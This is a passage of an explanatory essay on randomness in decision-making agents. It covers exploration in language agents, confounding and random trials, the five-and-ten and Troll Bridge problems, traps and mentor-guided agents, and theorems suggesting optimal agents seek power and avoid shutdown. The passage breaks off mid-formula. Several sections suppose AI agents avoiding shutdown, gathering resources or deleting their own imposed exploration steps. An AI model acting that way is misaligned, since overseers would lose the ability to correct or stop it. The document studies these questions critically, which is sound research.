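For longer tasks, *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained models over several attempts at the same task, so that an agent could explore in an early attempt and succeed in a later one. The trained models succeeded more often, kept more of the variety in the original model's behavior, and did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks.

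Another approach leaves the model unchanged and controls its exploration from outside. *DORA Explorer* (2026) does this with a setting that rises during a run, so the agent explores early and exploits later. Epsilon-greedy with a fixed epsilon instead explores at the same rate throughout.

These studies do not directly compare different places to add randomness to a language model. The easiest place is the choice of words, since a user can raise the "temperature", a setting that makes less likely words more common. But a model can phrase the same decision in many ways, so varying the wording doesn't necessarily vary the decisions, just as Ou's agents changed programming languages but not projects. An agent that acts through text can also fail by writing an invalid command, as *DORA Explorer* notes, and very random wording makes this more likely. Varying whole plans avoids both problems if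 the plans differ in more than wording.

The boat task suggests drawing a hypothesis at random and keeping it for a while. Suppose an agent is looking for the cause of a software failure and gives a network fault a probability of 50%, a wrong date 30% and a full disk 20%. It could use a random number generator to pick a cause with those probabilities, then investigate that cause thoroughly. If it drew again before every command, it would keep abandoning one investigation for another.

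A single agent has little reason to draw a hypothesis at random here, because it could start with the most likely cause and work down the list. Drawing is more useful when 20 copies of the agent work at the same time without communicating. They will all investigate the network if they start with the most likely cause, but if each draws its own hypothesis, about ten will investigate the network, six the date and four the disk. A coordinator could divide the work the same way without chance. And if the cause is a faulty cable that none of the copies has thought of, drawing from their list won't lead any of them to check it.

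## What can a random trial teach an agent, and what can it cost?

An agent that chooses an action by tossing a coin can learn what the action causes, which it often can't learn by watching others or by looking back at choices it made for its own reasons.

### Why random assignment identifies causes

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes doctors who prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthier patients, who eat better and would have recovered without it. Poorer patients tend to have weaker immune systems and react badly to the drug, but the doctors know none of this.

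Suppose there are 1,000 patients, half of them wealthy and half poor. Among the wealthy, 80% recover with or without the drug. Among the poor, 40% recover without it and 30% with it. The doctors give it to 90% of the wealthy patients and 10% of the poor ones. The table compares their results with those they would get, on average, if they assigned the drug by coin flip.

| Who decides | Recoveries with the drug | Recoveries without it |
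|---|---|---|
| The doctors | 375 of 500 (75%) | 220 of 500 (44%) |
| A coin | 275 of 500 (55%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |

The doctors' records make a slightly harmful drug look like an excellent one. Wealth affects both who gets the drug and who recovers, so statisticians call it a confounder. Assigning the drug by coin toss removes the first link, because nothing about a patient influences how the coin lands. On average, the two groups then have the same mix of wealth, diet and everything else, including factors nobody has thought of. In a small trial the groups may still differ by luck, but that error shrinks as the trial grows, whereas the error in the doctors' records would remain even with a million patients.

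Pearl's notation distinguishes the two kinds of evidence. P(y | x) is the probability of result y among people who got treatment x for the usual reasons. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone imposes x regardless of those reasons. Here, P(recovery | drug) is 0.75 and P(recovery | do(drug)) is 0.55.

An agent's own history can mislead it in the same way. A visitor who takes a taxi only when she is already late may notice that she misses more trains on taxi days. If she tossed a coin each morning to choose between the taxi and the bus, she would soon see that the taxi is faster.

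### When an inclination is evidence

Choosing by coin toss also discards information, because it ignores what the agent was about to do. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl illustrate this loss with an imaginary casino that has two slot machines. Which machine a gambler is drawn to depends on whether he is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking, though he doesn't realize it. The machines can detect both conditions and adjust their payouts. The four situations in the table are equally common, and bold type marks the machine the gambler is drawn to.

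| Chance of winning | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | **10%** | 50% | 40% | **20%** |
| Machine 2 | 50% | **10%** | **20%** | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, and state inspectors test this by paying random gamblers to play a randomly chosen machine. In the test, each machine pays out 30% of the time, so the casino passes.

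The inspectors' trial answers their question correctly but doesn't help a gambler. Both machines have the same average win rate, so a learning program that uses only those averages can't do better than a coin toss. Yet a gambler who always plays the machine he is *not* drawn to wins 45% of the time. A coin toss matches his inclination half the time, so it wins 30%, halfway between that 45% and the 15% he wins by following his inclination.

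The usual rule is to take the action a with the highest expected result when someone imposes it, E(Y | do(a)). Bareinboim and colleagues replace it with

maxₐ E(Yₐ | X = x)

Here x is the action the agent is inclined to take, and Yₐ is the result it would get from action a. When a differs from x, Yₐ is counterfactual, but the agent can still learn about it by experiment. It stops just before acting, notes its inclination, and then picks an action at random, keeping separate records for each inclination.

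In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard posterior-sampling program that ignored inclinations won about 150 fewer times than a player who could see the hidden factors. A program that took inclinations into account won about 11 fewer times than that player. The gap fell to about one win when the program also started with the records of ordinary gamblers and favored the better-looking machine early on.

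In a second casino, gamblers who follow their inclination win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2. But when machines are assigned at random, machine 2 is slightly better, with a 37.5% chance of winning compared with 35% on machine 1. Gamblers who go against their inclination again have a 45% chance of winning, which is better than always playing either machine.

These casinos are contrived, and using the inclination as evidence helps only if it reflects something the agent can't observe directly. A gambler who knew he was drunk and saw the lights could use those facts instead. But a doctor's hunch about a patient might well reflect signs she couldn't list, and a trial that ignores the hunch can find only the drug that is better on average.

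### The five-and-ten problem

Researchers in agent foundations, who study idealized agents that can reason about themselves, have used random trials to solve the problem of how an agent should evaluate an action it is certain it won't take. For example, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $5, what should it believe would happen if it took the $10?

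The usual formula for a conditional probability gives no answer. The probability of getting $10 if it takes the $10 bill is

P(takes $10 and gets $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0

The agent could therefore believe that taking the $10 bill would get it nothing, and so take the $5. Because it would never take the $10, it would never find out that it was wrong.

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* shows how an agent can even prove such a belief. Their agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The argument then goes as follows:

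1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5.
4. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its first part is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.

A system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. This is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. The agent can follow the five steps itself, so it can prove P, and it takes the $5.

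A little natural uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly because it would be malfunctioning. If this is its only reason for going left, it has made a mistake.

The usual fix is to force the agent to take every action occasionally. If it faces the problem many times and randomly takes the $10 bill 1% of the time, it will see that doing so gets it $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it might treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One method is to have it take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

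Rare trials still give less reliable estimates. *Musings on Exploration* points out that dividing by a small probability magnifies errors. If the agent takes an action 1% of the time, an error of 0.001 in the numerator becomes an error of 0.1 in the estimate.

It is also not obvious how random trials could help an agent that faces a choice only once. In a discussion of *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, one commenter calls exploration "a hack" in such cases, because the agent has no later rounds in which to use what it learns. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* suggests that the agent could learn by simulating simpler agents like itself facing the same choice. Some of the simulated agents would explore, and the real agent would see what happened to them.

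### Learning only what follows from a surprise

Demski objects in *Predictable Exploration* that a random trial shows what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably, and that taking the same action routinely may have a different result.

Newcomb's problem is the standard example. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected it to take both. Taking both boxes gives the agent $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever the opaque box contains. But agents that predictably take only the opaque box get $1 million, compared with $1,000 for agents that predictably take both. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational.

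Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, consider a predictor that knows the agent's policy but not its random draws. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The agent's expected winnings are

1,000,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p)

so it does best by always taking one box. Suppose a learning agent starts out taking one box 99% of the time and both boxes 1% of the time. Taking one box pays $990,000 on average, and taking both pays $991,000. The agent concludes that taking both is better and does so more and more often. By the time it takes both boxes 99% of the time, one box pays $10,000 on average and both pay $11,000. Its experiments still favor taking both, although its average winnings have fallen from $990,010 to $10,990.

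Bell and colleagues proved that this result is general. If a learning program of this common type keeps trying every action and settles on a policy, every action in that policy must look best to an agent already following it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes meets this condition. In Death in Damascus, only an even coin toss does. An epsilon-greedy agent never chooses the two actions with equal probability, so it never settles.

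They also give a more practical example, in which a company tests careful and aggressive driving by having a self-driving car choose between them at random each day. Other drivers wouldn't know which kind of day it was, so careful driving might add little time to trips and prevent many accidents. But once thousands of cars always drove carefully, people would learn that they could cut in front of them. Human drivers have already bullied cautious self-driving cars. The random trial would have missed this, because it measured careful driving among people who didn't expect it.

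Demski's first idea is to explore in a way that others can predict. But if the agent can predict its own exploration too, it again has to divide by zero. Other players may also exploit its predictability. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who predictably cooperates invites the other to defect, so exploring this way would teach the agent to defect as well.

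To avoid the second drawback, Demski proposes exploring over policies instead of actions. One policy, which he calls NicerBot, is to cooperate with a slightly higher probability than the other player. If the margin is one percentage point and two NicerBots each expect the other to cooperate half the time, each raises its own probability to 51%, then 52%, and so on until both always cooperate. An opponent who can see that the agent is trying out NicerBot has a reason to cooperate, and the agent learns that the policy gets good results. Demski admits that a shrewd opponent might refuse to cooperate until the agent tried an even more generous policy.

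He addresses the other drawback by having the agent choose its policy early, after only a little reasoning, and use all its later reasoning to carry that policy out. At that point, the agent hasn't worked out what it will do, so it can still compare policies. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he argues that such an agent would learn to take the $10 bill. He argues that it would also take one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where it has more computing power than the predictor, because it chooses its policy before it can work out what the predictor has done, while it can still see that the prediction depends on the policy.

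But Demski has no principled way to decide how early the agent should choose, and calls the method "a dirty trick". An agent that chooses too soon relies on wild guesses, and waiting too long lets it learn what it wanted to ignore. The method also fails on a problem called Troll Bridge.

### Troll Bridge

In the version in *Musings on Exploration*, an agent gets 0.5 for staying on its side of a river and 1 for crossing a bridge. But if it crosses because of an exploration step, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

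Suppose the agent explores in 1% of rounds by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. If it starts out believing that crossing is dangerous, it crosses only as a result of a coin toss, and the bridge blows up every time. This confirms its belief, and it averages 0.4975 per round. If it starts out believing that crossing is safe, it crosses deliberately in the other 99% of rounds and averages 0.9925. The bridge and the exploration rule are the same in both cases, but the random trials consistently mislead the pessimistic agent about what would happen if it crossed on purpose.

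*Musings on Exploration*, which otherwise opposes forced exploration, calls this an unfair test. One could design a troll to punish almost any method of exploring. A person might never learn to cross either, if the troll blew up the bridge whenever she thought, "I feel like doing something unusual." The troll disables randomized trials, which are among the best ways to learn about causes, so we shouldn't expect an agent to do well there. The essay at first treats posterior sampling as an exception, but after a commenter objects that it also randomizes, its author concedes that a troll could target it too.

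Demski largely agrees about agents that learn only from rewards. In *Troll Bridge*, he compares them to someone who stops putting his hand in a fire because it burns him every time. He thinks the real problem concerns agents that also reason logically, and he credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. Here the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or because its logic contains a contradiction. The agent can then reason as follows:

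1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to an explosion.
2. Then I will expect 0 from crossing and 0.5 from staying, so I will not cross deliberately.
3. If I cross anyway, I must be exploring, or my logic must be contradictory.
4. In both cases, the troll blows up the bridge.
5. So if I can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it does.

By Löb's theorem, the agent can now prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it stays where it is. An agent based on logical induction that starts out optimistic might cross safely for a long time, then discover this proof and never cross deliberately again. The size of the loss makes no difference. In one version, staying is worth 0 and crossing safely is worth 10, and the agent refuses to cross even if it would lose only 0.000001 in an explosion.

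The complaint that the problem is unfair is convincing for the simple version, in which the troll punishes experiments and the agent naturally concludes that crossing is unsafe. It is weaker for the logical version, because the agent could cross safely if it didn't accept the proof. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski suggests that the agent's estimate of an action's effects could, in some hypothetical situations, differ from what it can prove about the action, but he had not yet worked out a theory that does this.

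### Traps

A troll costs the pessimist half a point per round, but some experiments end the agent's chances of learning anything else. A trap is an action whose bad result the agent can never undo. Suppose an agent explores with an epsilon of 0.01, and one of its 100 possible actions is fatal. Its chance of taking the fatal action at random is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per step. Its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is

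(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

After 100,000 steps, it is about 1 in 22,000.

Exploring less over time only delays the agent's death if it still explores forever. If epsilon is 1/t at step t, the agent has about a 91% chance of surviving 10,000 steps, but its chance of survival keeps falling toward zero after that. If epsilon is 1/t², it has a 98% chance of surviving forever, but it takes fewer than two random actions on average in total, so it will never try most of the 100 actions by chance.

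Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that an agent can always get from any state to any other. This is true of a simulated robot that is reset before each attempt, but not of an airplane, which may crash if it tries flying downward near the ground.

A Bayes-optimal agent is never forced to explore, but it may miss the best option, like the diner who never tried the new dish, or start exploring and give up too soon. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions, pictured here as buttons. The left button always gives a reward of 0.5. The right button gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 on every step after that. There is a 25% chance that it gives 1 from the start and a 50% chance that it never does. A reward counts 0.9 times as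 much as the same reward one step earlier, and the total is scaled so that getting 1 forever is worth 1.

Always pressing the left button is worth 0.5. Pressing the right button first and staying with it only if it gives a reward is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the agent should try it. But if the agent tries the right button at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the button will never give a reward rises to about 99%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent presses the left button from then on, even if the right one would have started giving rewards at step 101.

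Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a Bayesian agent with unfortunate starting beliefs might never explore. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that gives some probability to every computable environment and maximizes its expected reward, with rewards between 0 and 1.

Suppose AIXI's starting beliefs strongly favor a world in which any departure from a certain policy leads to "hell", meaning a reward of 0 forever. As long as the agent follows the policy, this world looks exactly like an ordinary one, so no observation makes hell less probable. If c is a small number, Leike and Hutter can set the beliefs so that the world with hell always has a probability of 1/(1 + c). Departing from the policy is then worth at most

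c/(1 + c)

which is less than c. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than c from it. With c = 0.01, it is 99% sure of hell, and it would stick to a policy worth 0.02 even if another action would actually bring it 1 forever. In a task where it has to predict a series of zeros and ones, it could go on getting only a third of them right, when random guessing would get half.

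Leike and Hutter consider these starting beliefs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of natural ones. Forced exploration would free the agent from its dogma, but they point out that it would also make the agent do things it believes, perhaps correctly, to be extremely dangerous.

### Why trying everything ends badly

Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem about this worry for agents that are asymptotically optimal. In any computable environment, such an agent eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. This requirement seems modest, since even an agent in a trap meets it if nothing it could do would help.

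The guarantee nevertheless requires the agent to keep trying every computable course of action in every situation that keeps recurring. If it stopped trying one, there would be a computable environment, identical to the real one so far, in which one more attempt would bring the highest possible reward forever. The agent has to succeed in that environment too, so it can't stop. If a course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving k attempts is at most 0.99ᵏ, which falls toward zero as k grows.

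So the agent will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call losing this ability incapacitation, because anyone who can act freely in the real world can get killed. They assume that the real environment doesn't offer nearly perfect rewards forever, because an agent that found such rewards could stop exploring.

The theorem applies equally to an agent that works through its options in a fixed order, so the danger does not come from randomness itself. It covers posterior sampling and two methods that explore when they expect to gain information. It does not establish how soon the disaster comes, and it applies only to agents that do not rule out any computable environment. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. By never testing the idea, he gave up any guarantee of finding the best way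 to get around.

### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploring to a mentor, such as a person who knows the dangers. At each step, Mentee either takes the action it thinks best or lets the mentor act. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn a lot about the environment or the mentor's behavior. Its starting uncertainty is finite, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and the probability that it defers falls toward zero. The researchers proved that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and it may do better.

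The test of Mentee used a grid of 100 cells. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 on every step after an agent entered it. Each of the other cells had a 75% chance of giving a reward of 1. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

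The comparison is uneven because only Mentee had help from a mentor who knew where the traps were. The proof also doesn't guarantee safety. Mentee could still walk into a trap while doing what it wrongly estimates to be best, and a mentor who doesn't recognize a danger may lead it there. But the experiment shows that a mentor with no skill except avoiding traps can be enough. Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood, when parents try to limit the risk of a child's experiments to a broken arm rather than a broken neck.

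*Musings on Exploration* favors a similar arrangement, in which the agent asks a person whenever it suspects a trap. Later, the agent could rule out many dangers without testing them directly. For instance, smaller explosions in uninhabited places show what firing a whole nuclear arsenal would do. A commenter replies that some traps give no advance evidence, so no agent can be sure of avoiding them all. Suppose one action has a 70% chance of leading to heaven and a 30% chance of leading to hell, and the only other action has a 50% chance of each. The agent should take the first action, but it may still end up in hell.

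### Would an agent remove its own exploration steps?

Forced exploration makes an agent do something other than what it thinks best. *Musings on Exploration* predicts that a capable agent that could rewrite its own program would therefore delete the exploration steps. AIXI, for example, estimates that its plain policy is worth more than the same policy with random exploration added. The averaging argument applies here because AIXI already counts the value of information when it chooses.

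Demski was not convinced, and argues in a comment on the essay that an agent would keep its exploration steps if they were useful and it could recognize this. In some designs, an agent that couldn't explore would have no meaningful estimates of what its other actions would do. An agent with such a design might foresee that deleting its exploration steps would leave it unable to reason about its choices, as in the five-and-ten problem.

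By 2021, when he wrote *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he had moved closer to the essay's position. He noted that if there were a button that destroyed the world, an agent forced to explore would eventually press it. He preferred agents that experiment only when they expect the information to be worth the risk, and he hoped to prove that such an agent would explore everything it did not consider too dangerous.

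An agent's willingness to delete its exploration steps is weak evidence that it doesn't need them. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent is 99% sure that any departure from its policy leads to hell, so it would delete its exploration steps whether or not hell existed.

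## What would an agent with a randomly drawn goal do?

A robot that practices by reaching for random points draws one outcome at a time as its goal. An agent could instead draw a whole utility function, giving every possible outcome a random value, and then pursue it as well as it can. One can often predict such an agent's first move better than chance, but the prediction depends on what the random values are assigned to.

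### Two doors

An agent stands in front of two doors. The first leads to one room, and the second leads to three. The agent can't leave whichever room it enters. Each room has a random value between 0 and 1, drawn independently of the others, and the agent knows all four values.

If the agent picks a door at random, it takes the second door half the time. If it wants the most valuable room, it takes the second door three quarters of the time, because each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best and three of them are behind that door. With n rooms behind the second door and one behind the first, the probability is n/(n + 1). This holds as long as no two rooms have the same value and every way of assigning a given set of values to the rooms is equally likely, even if the values aren't uniformly distributed or independent.

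An agent that picks one of the four rooms at random and walks there also takes the second door three quarters of the time. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) liken this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. If the chosen room turns out to be locked, an agent with a random utility function can go to its second choice, while an agent given only a random target has no basis for choosing another room.

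Random actions and random goals also differ when an option involves chance. Suppose the agent can enter room A, enter room B, or take an elevator that is equally likely to stop at room C or room D. If it picks one of these options at random, it takes the elevator a third of the time. If it maximizes a randomly drawn utility function, it takes the elevator only when the average of C and D is higher than both A and B. This happens 7/24 of the time, or about 29%, because an average of two random values is seldom very high.

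In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow finds two opposing biases in an imaginary agent called Sia, whose desires are random. Sia is somewhat biased toward early choices that leave her more choices later, because more plans begin with them. But those plans also tend to leave more to chance, which biases her against them. Gallow does not know which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

### The option-keeping theorem

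Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version of the two-door result. They assume a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and a reward function that gives each state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy for that reward function. One action is then optimal for at least as many reward functions as another if two conditions hold:

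- The futures available after the first action include a copy of those available after the second. This means that one could turn the second set into part of the first by swapping pairs of states.
- The agent can reach the states that follow either action only by taking one of those actions now.

In the two-door example, swapping the single room with any of the other three produces the copy.

"Most reward functions" refers to a count of all the ways to assign any given reward function's values to the states. With one room behind the first door and three behind the second, four different values can be assigned in 24 ways, of which six put the highest value behind the first door and 18 put it behind the second. The 2019 theorem guarantees only that at least as many arrangements favor the second door as the first. Turner and Tadepalli later proved the 3-to-1 ratio by showing that three different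 swaps turn each arrangement favoring the first door into one favoring the second.

The agent also has to care about the future. Suppose each door opens into a hallway with its own random reward. An agent that cares only about its next step will take each door half the time, no matter how many rooms are behind it.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward an optimal agent could get from there onward, averaged over a range of reward functions. With uniform values, this is 0.5 behind the first door and 0.75 behind the second. They also proved that if there are several states where an agent could stay forever, agents maximizing their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any particular one. In many models, being shut down is such a state, so the optimal policy avoids it for most reward functions.

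They conjectured that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that this doesn't follow. An agent might keep its options open to help people or save the whales, and we can't infer from its preference for more options how much harm it would do to get them. This seems right, because the theorem compares numbers of reward functions, and the harm would depend on what else the agent valued.

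### Random numbers at the chessboard

An experiment in chess tested a similar idea. A chess program usually looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and assumes that each player will choose their own best moves. Beal and Smith (1994) replaced the scores with random numbers. The program played at random when it looked only one move ahead, but it became much stronger as it looked further ahead.

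Levene and Fenner explain why in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*. Suppose White is considering two moves and looks ahead only as far as Black's reply. One move leaves Black a single reply, and the other leaves three. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. The lowest of the four random scores is among the three replies 75% of the time, so White chooses the more restrictive move 75% of the time. In deeper searches, the random scores also favor moves that leave White more choices later. Restricting the opponent and keeping one's own pieces mobile usually help in chess, so the program plays sensibly even though its scores contain no information about what makes a position good.

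Seeing checkmates in advance could explain some of the improvement. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values*, Beal and Smith controlled for this by using an opponent that looked equally far ahead but scored every unfinished position as zero. They also tried adding small random numbers to the scores of a program that counted the value of the pieces. Looking five half-moves ahead, it scored 63% against the same program without the random numbers. When both programs also followed sequences of captures to the end, it scored 97%.

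This chess program draws new scores for every search. It still makes progress, unlike an agent that keeps changing its random destination, because mobility is useful whatever scores it draws next.

Levene and Fenner also note that if every position offered the same number of moves, the program would be equally likely to choose any move.

### What the values attach to

Turner describes an agent that controls a picture by flipping one pixel at a time. A small version has four pixels and three steps. If the agent flips the first pixel on its first step, the screen freezes and the agent's later commands do nothing. An agent that acts at random therefore freezes the screen 25% of the time.

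For an agent with a randomly drawn utility function, the answer depends on what gets a value:

| What gets an independent random value | How many there are | How many involve freezing the screen | Chance that the agent freezes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each complete sequence of commands | 64 | 16 | 25% |
| Each complete sequence of pictures | 49 | 1 | 2% |
| Each final picture, marked "frozen" or "live" | 9 | 1 | 11% |

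In the first row, the agent can continue in 16 ways after any first command, and each continuation has its own value even if the commands have no effect. Each of the four commands is therefore equally likely to begin the best sequence, and the same is true at every later step. Someone who didn't know the agent's utility function could not distinguish its behavior from random action. Turner compares this behavior to random twitching.

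In the second row, the agent cares about what it sees. Freezing the screen leaves only one possible sequence of pictures, while each of the other three first commands leaves 16, so the agent now strongly tends to keep the screen working. This tendency is weaker in the last row because many sequences end in the same picture.

The two-door example changes in the same way. Suppose the single room behind the first door contains three buttons that do nothing. If the agent cares which button it presses, there are three outcomes it could value behind each door, and it takes the second door only half the time.

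A very detailed description of the world can have the same effect as a record of commands. If the laws of physics are reversible, different sequences of actions always lead to different complete physical states, even when nobody could see the difference. An agent that assigns an independent random value to each of those states could again behave as if it were twitching. For the agent to tend to keep its options open, the outcomes it values must leave out most of this detail, much as "take the bus" leaves out the movements of the passenger's legs.

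### Goals that fit any behavior

Rohin Shah makes a related point in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. For any policy, one can write down a utility function that the policy maximizes. If h is everything that has happened so far and a is the next action, the function is

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after h, and 0 otherwise

A robot that constantly twitches maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. Similarly, if someone picks an agent's response to every possible history at random in advance, the agent maximizes a function that rewards exactly those responses. Shah argues that such agents could even be intelligent, because they could predict the world accurately but ignore their predictions when they act. So we can't conclude that an agent has goals in the ordinary sense just because it maximizes some utility function.

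One commenter points out that the robot might skip a twitch to plug itself in, because it could then twitch for longer. To prevent this, the utility function has to give no further utility after the robot first departs from the policy.

The same commenter doubts that agents with arbitrary policies could exist, because they would need an enormous table of instructions. Five actions over 100 steps give about 8 × 10⁶⁹ possible sequences, far too many to store a value for each. But as Shah replies, one could build a robot that twitches at random, which needs no table.

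Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses agents that take some actions at random to question the claim that most utility functions lead agents to keep their options open. Suppose 10% of an agent's actions are random. Any simple utility function will eventually fail to predict one of those actions. After 10,000 actions, a utility function that fits all of them might have to account for 1,000 random ones. A very short program can therefore produce behavior that fits only very complicated utility functions, and these functions need not favor keeping options open.

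Other researchers gave several replies:

- We could say that the agent maximizes a simple function except that 10% of its actions are random. Ngo expected this reply, which requires a theory of agents with limited abilities.
- Random actions can serve a simple goal, such as winning at rock-paper-scissors against strong opponents. Ngo answered that he meant agents whose randomness has no such purpose.
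- If the description of the world includes a note saying "this action was random", a simple utility function can count those notes. Ngo objected that we would then need a different kind of note for every way an agent might make decisions.

The two sides are partly counting different things. Turner and colleagues start with a reward function and work out what an optimal agent would do, while Ngo starts with behavior and looks for a utility function that fits it. His argument shows that a result about most reward functions doesn't automatically apply to most agents, though it doesn't refute the theorem.

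### Which goals are "most" goals?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to assume as little as possible about how an agent gets its utility function. He requires three things of the probability distribution:

1. Swapping the utilities of any outcomes makes a utility function neither more nor less likely.
2. Every region of possible utility functions has some probability.
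3. The agent has no chance of being indifferent among all outcomes.

Tarsney proves that an agent with a randomly drawn goal is more likely than not to choose a path that offers everything another path offers and more. If the added possibilities extend the others in every direction, for example by improving the agent's chances of getting whatever it might want, the agent is almost certain to choose that path. But most real choices close off some possibilities and open up others, and Tarsney shows that we often can't rank such options by power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

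His first condition also requires a list of outcomes, and we can divide the world into outcomes in many ways. Thorstad shows that the division can change what a random goal favors. In the original model, an agent that shuts down stays in one state forever. Thorstad replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states (such as counting sheep) that the agent can never leave. If there are three permanent states outside Dreamland and 97 inside, a random utility function favors Dreamland 97% of the time.

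Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If they accept the result, they must also accept that we can make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If they reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between one imaginary sheep and another, they give up the assumption that every state gets its value separately.

The second reply is more plausible, and it also applies to the two doors. If the three rooms behind the second door are so alike that they always have the same value, the agent takes that door only half the time, because three rooms count as three chances of finding something good only if the agent might value them differently.

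Perhaps simple goals should get more probability than complicated ones. A common method is to halve a goal's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. Shah at first suggested that the theorem would still hold, because a rearranged reward function can be described as the original plus a swap. Another commenter pointed out that the description must also specify which swap. If 1,024 swaps each produce a reward function that makes the agent keep its options open, specifying one of them takes 10 bits, which divides the probability of each rearranged function by 1,024. Together, the rearranged functions are then no more probable than the original. Shah withdrew the claim, though he still expected a similar tendency in practice.

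Gallow challenges critics of his chosen distribution to say which one they would use instead. That is a reasonable request, but his distribution isn't right just because critics fail to offer a better one. As with Bertrand's random chord, there may be no right choice until we know what process produces the goal.

### Goals that come from training

Trained AI systems do not get their goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would have done if those values were rearranged. To draw a conclusion about a real system, we would need some reason to think that training could easily have produced the rearranged values instead.

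Turner and Tadepalli also ask whether changing the reward changes what a trained agent does. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that could reach any screen would leave the room for most reward functions. But an early learning program called DQN explored too poorly to get out, so no reward for items in other rooms could make it leave. They expect better training methods to respond more to changes in the reward, and therefore to produce agents that keep more options open.

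Ngo suspects that a network with random initial settings, trained on a random reward function, would soon get stuck in some mediocre behavior and never form anything we would call a goal. An agent that could already plan well before training might learn goals, but they could differ from the reward function it was trained on.

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected more generally to counting arguments about trained systems. Of all the functions that fit a neural network's training examples, the great majority give wrong answers on new examples. From a simple count, we would therefore expect networks to almost never generalize, but they often do. A defender can reply that we should give more weight to the functions that training finds easily. This is a good reply, but it requires us to study the training process, which counting can't replace.

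Turner now largely agrees with his critics. He says Ngo was right to call his focus on optimal policies misguided. He stands by the mathematics of his pixel example but considers it irrelevant in practice to AI safety, because it treats rewards as if they were the agent's goals. The theorems are still useful for working out what follows from a goal once an agent has it.

### Measuring side effects with random goals

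Random reward functions are also useful even if no agent gets its goals by chance. Turner uses them in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), to discourage an agent from causing side effects. A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room quickly may forget to penalize it for breaking a vase, and nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone.

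The method, called attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some extra reward functions, which can be random. The agent doesn't try to maximize them. It uses them to measure how much an action would change what it could achieve. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward it could get under extra function i if it took action a in state s and then did its best. With n extra functions, the agent subtracts this penalty from its ordinary reward:

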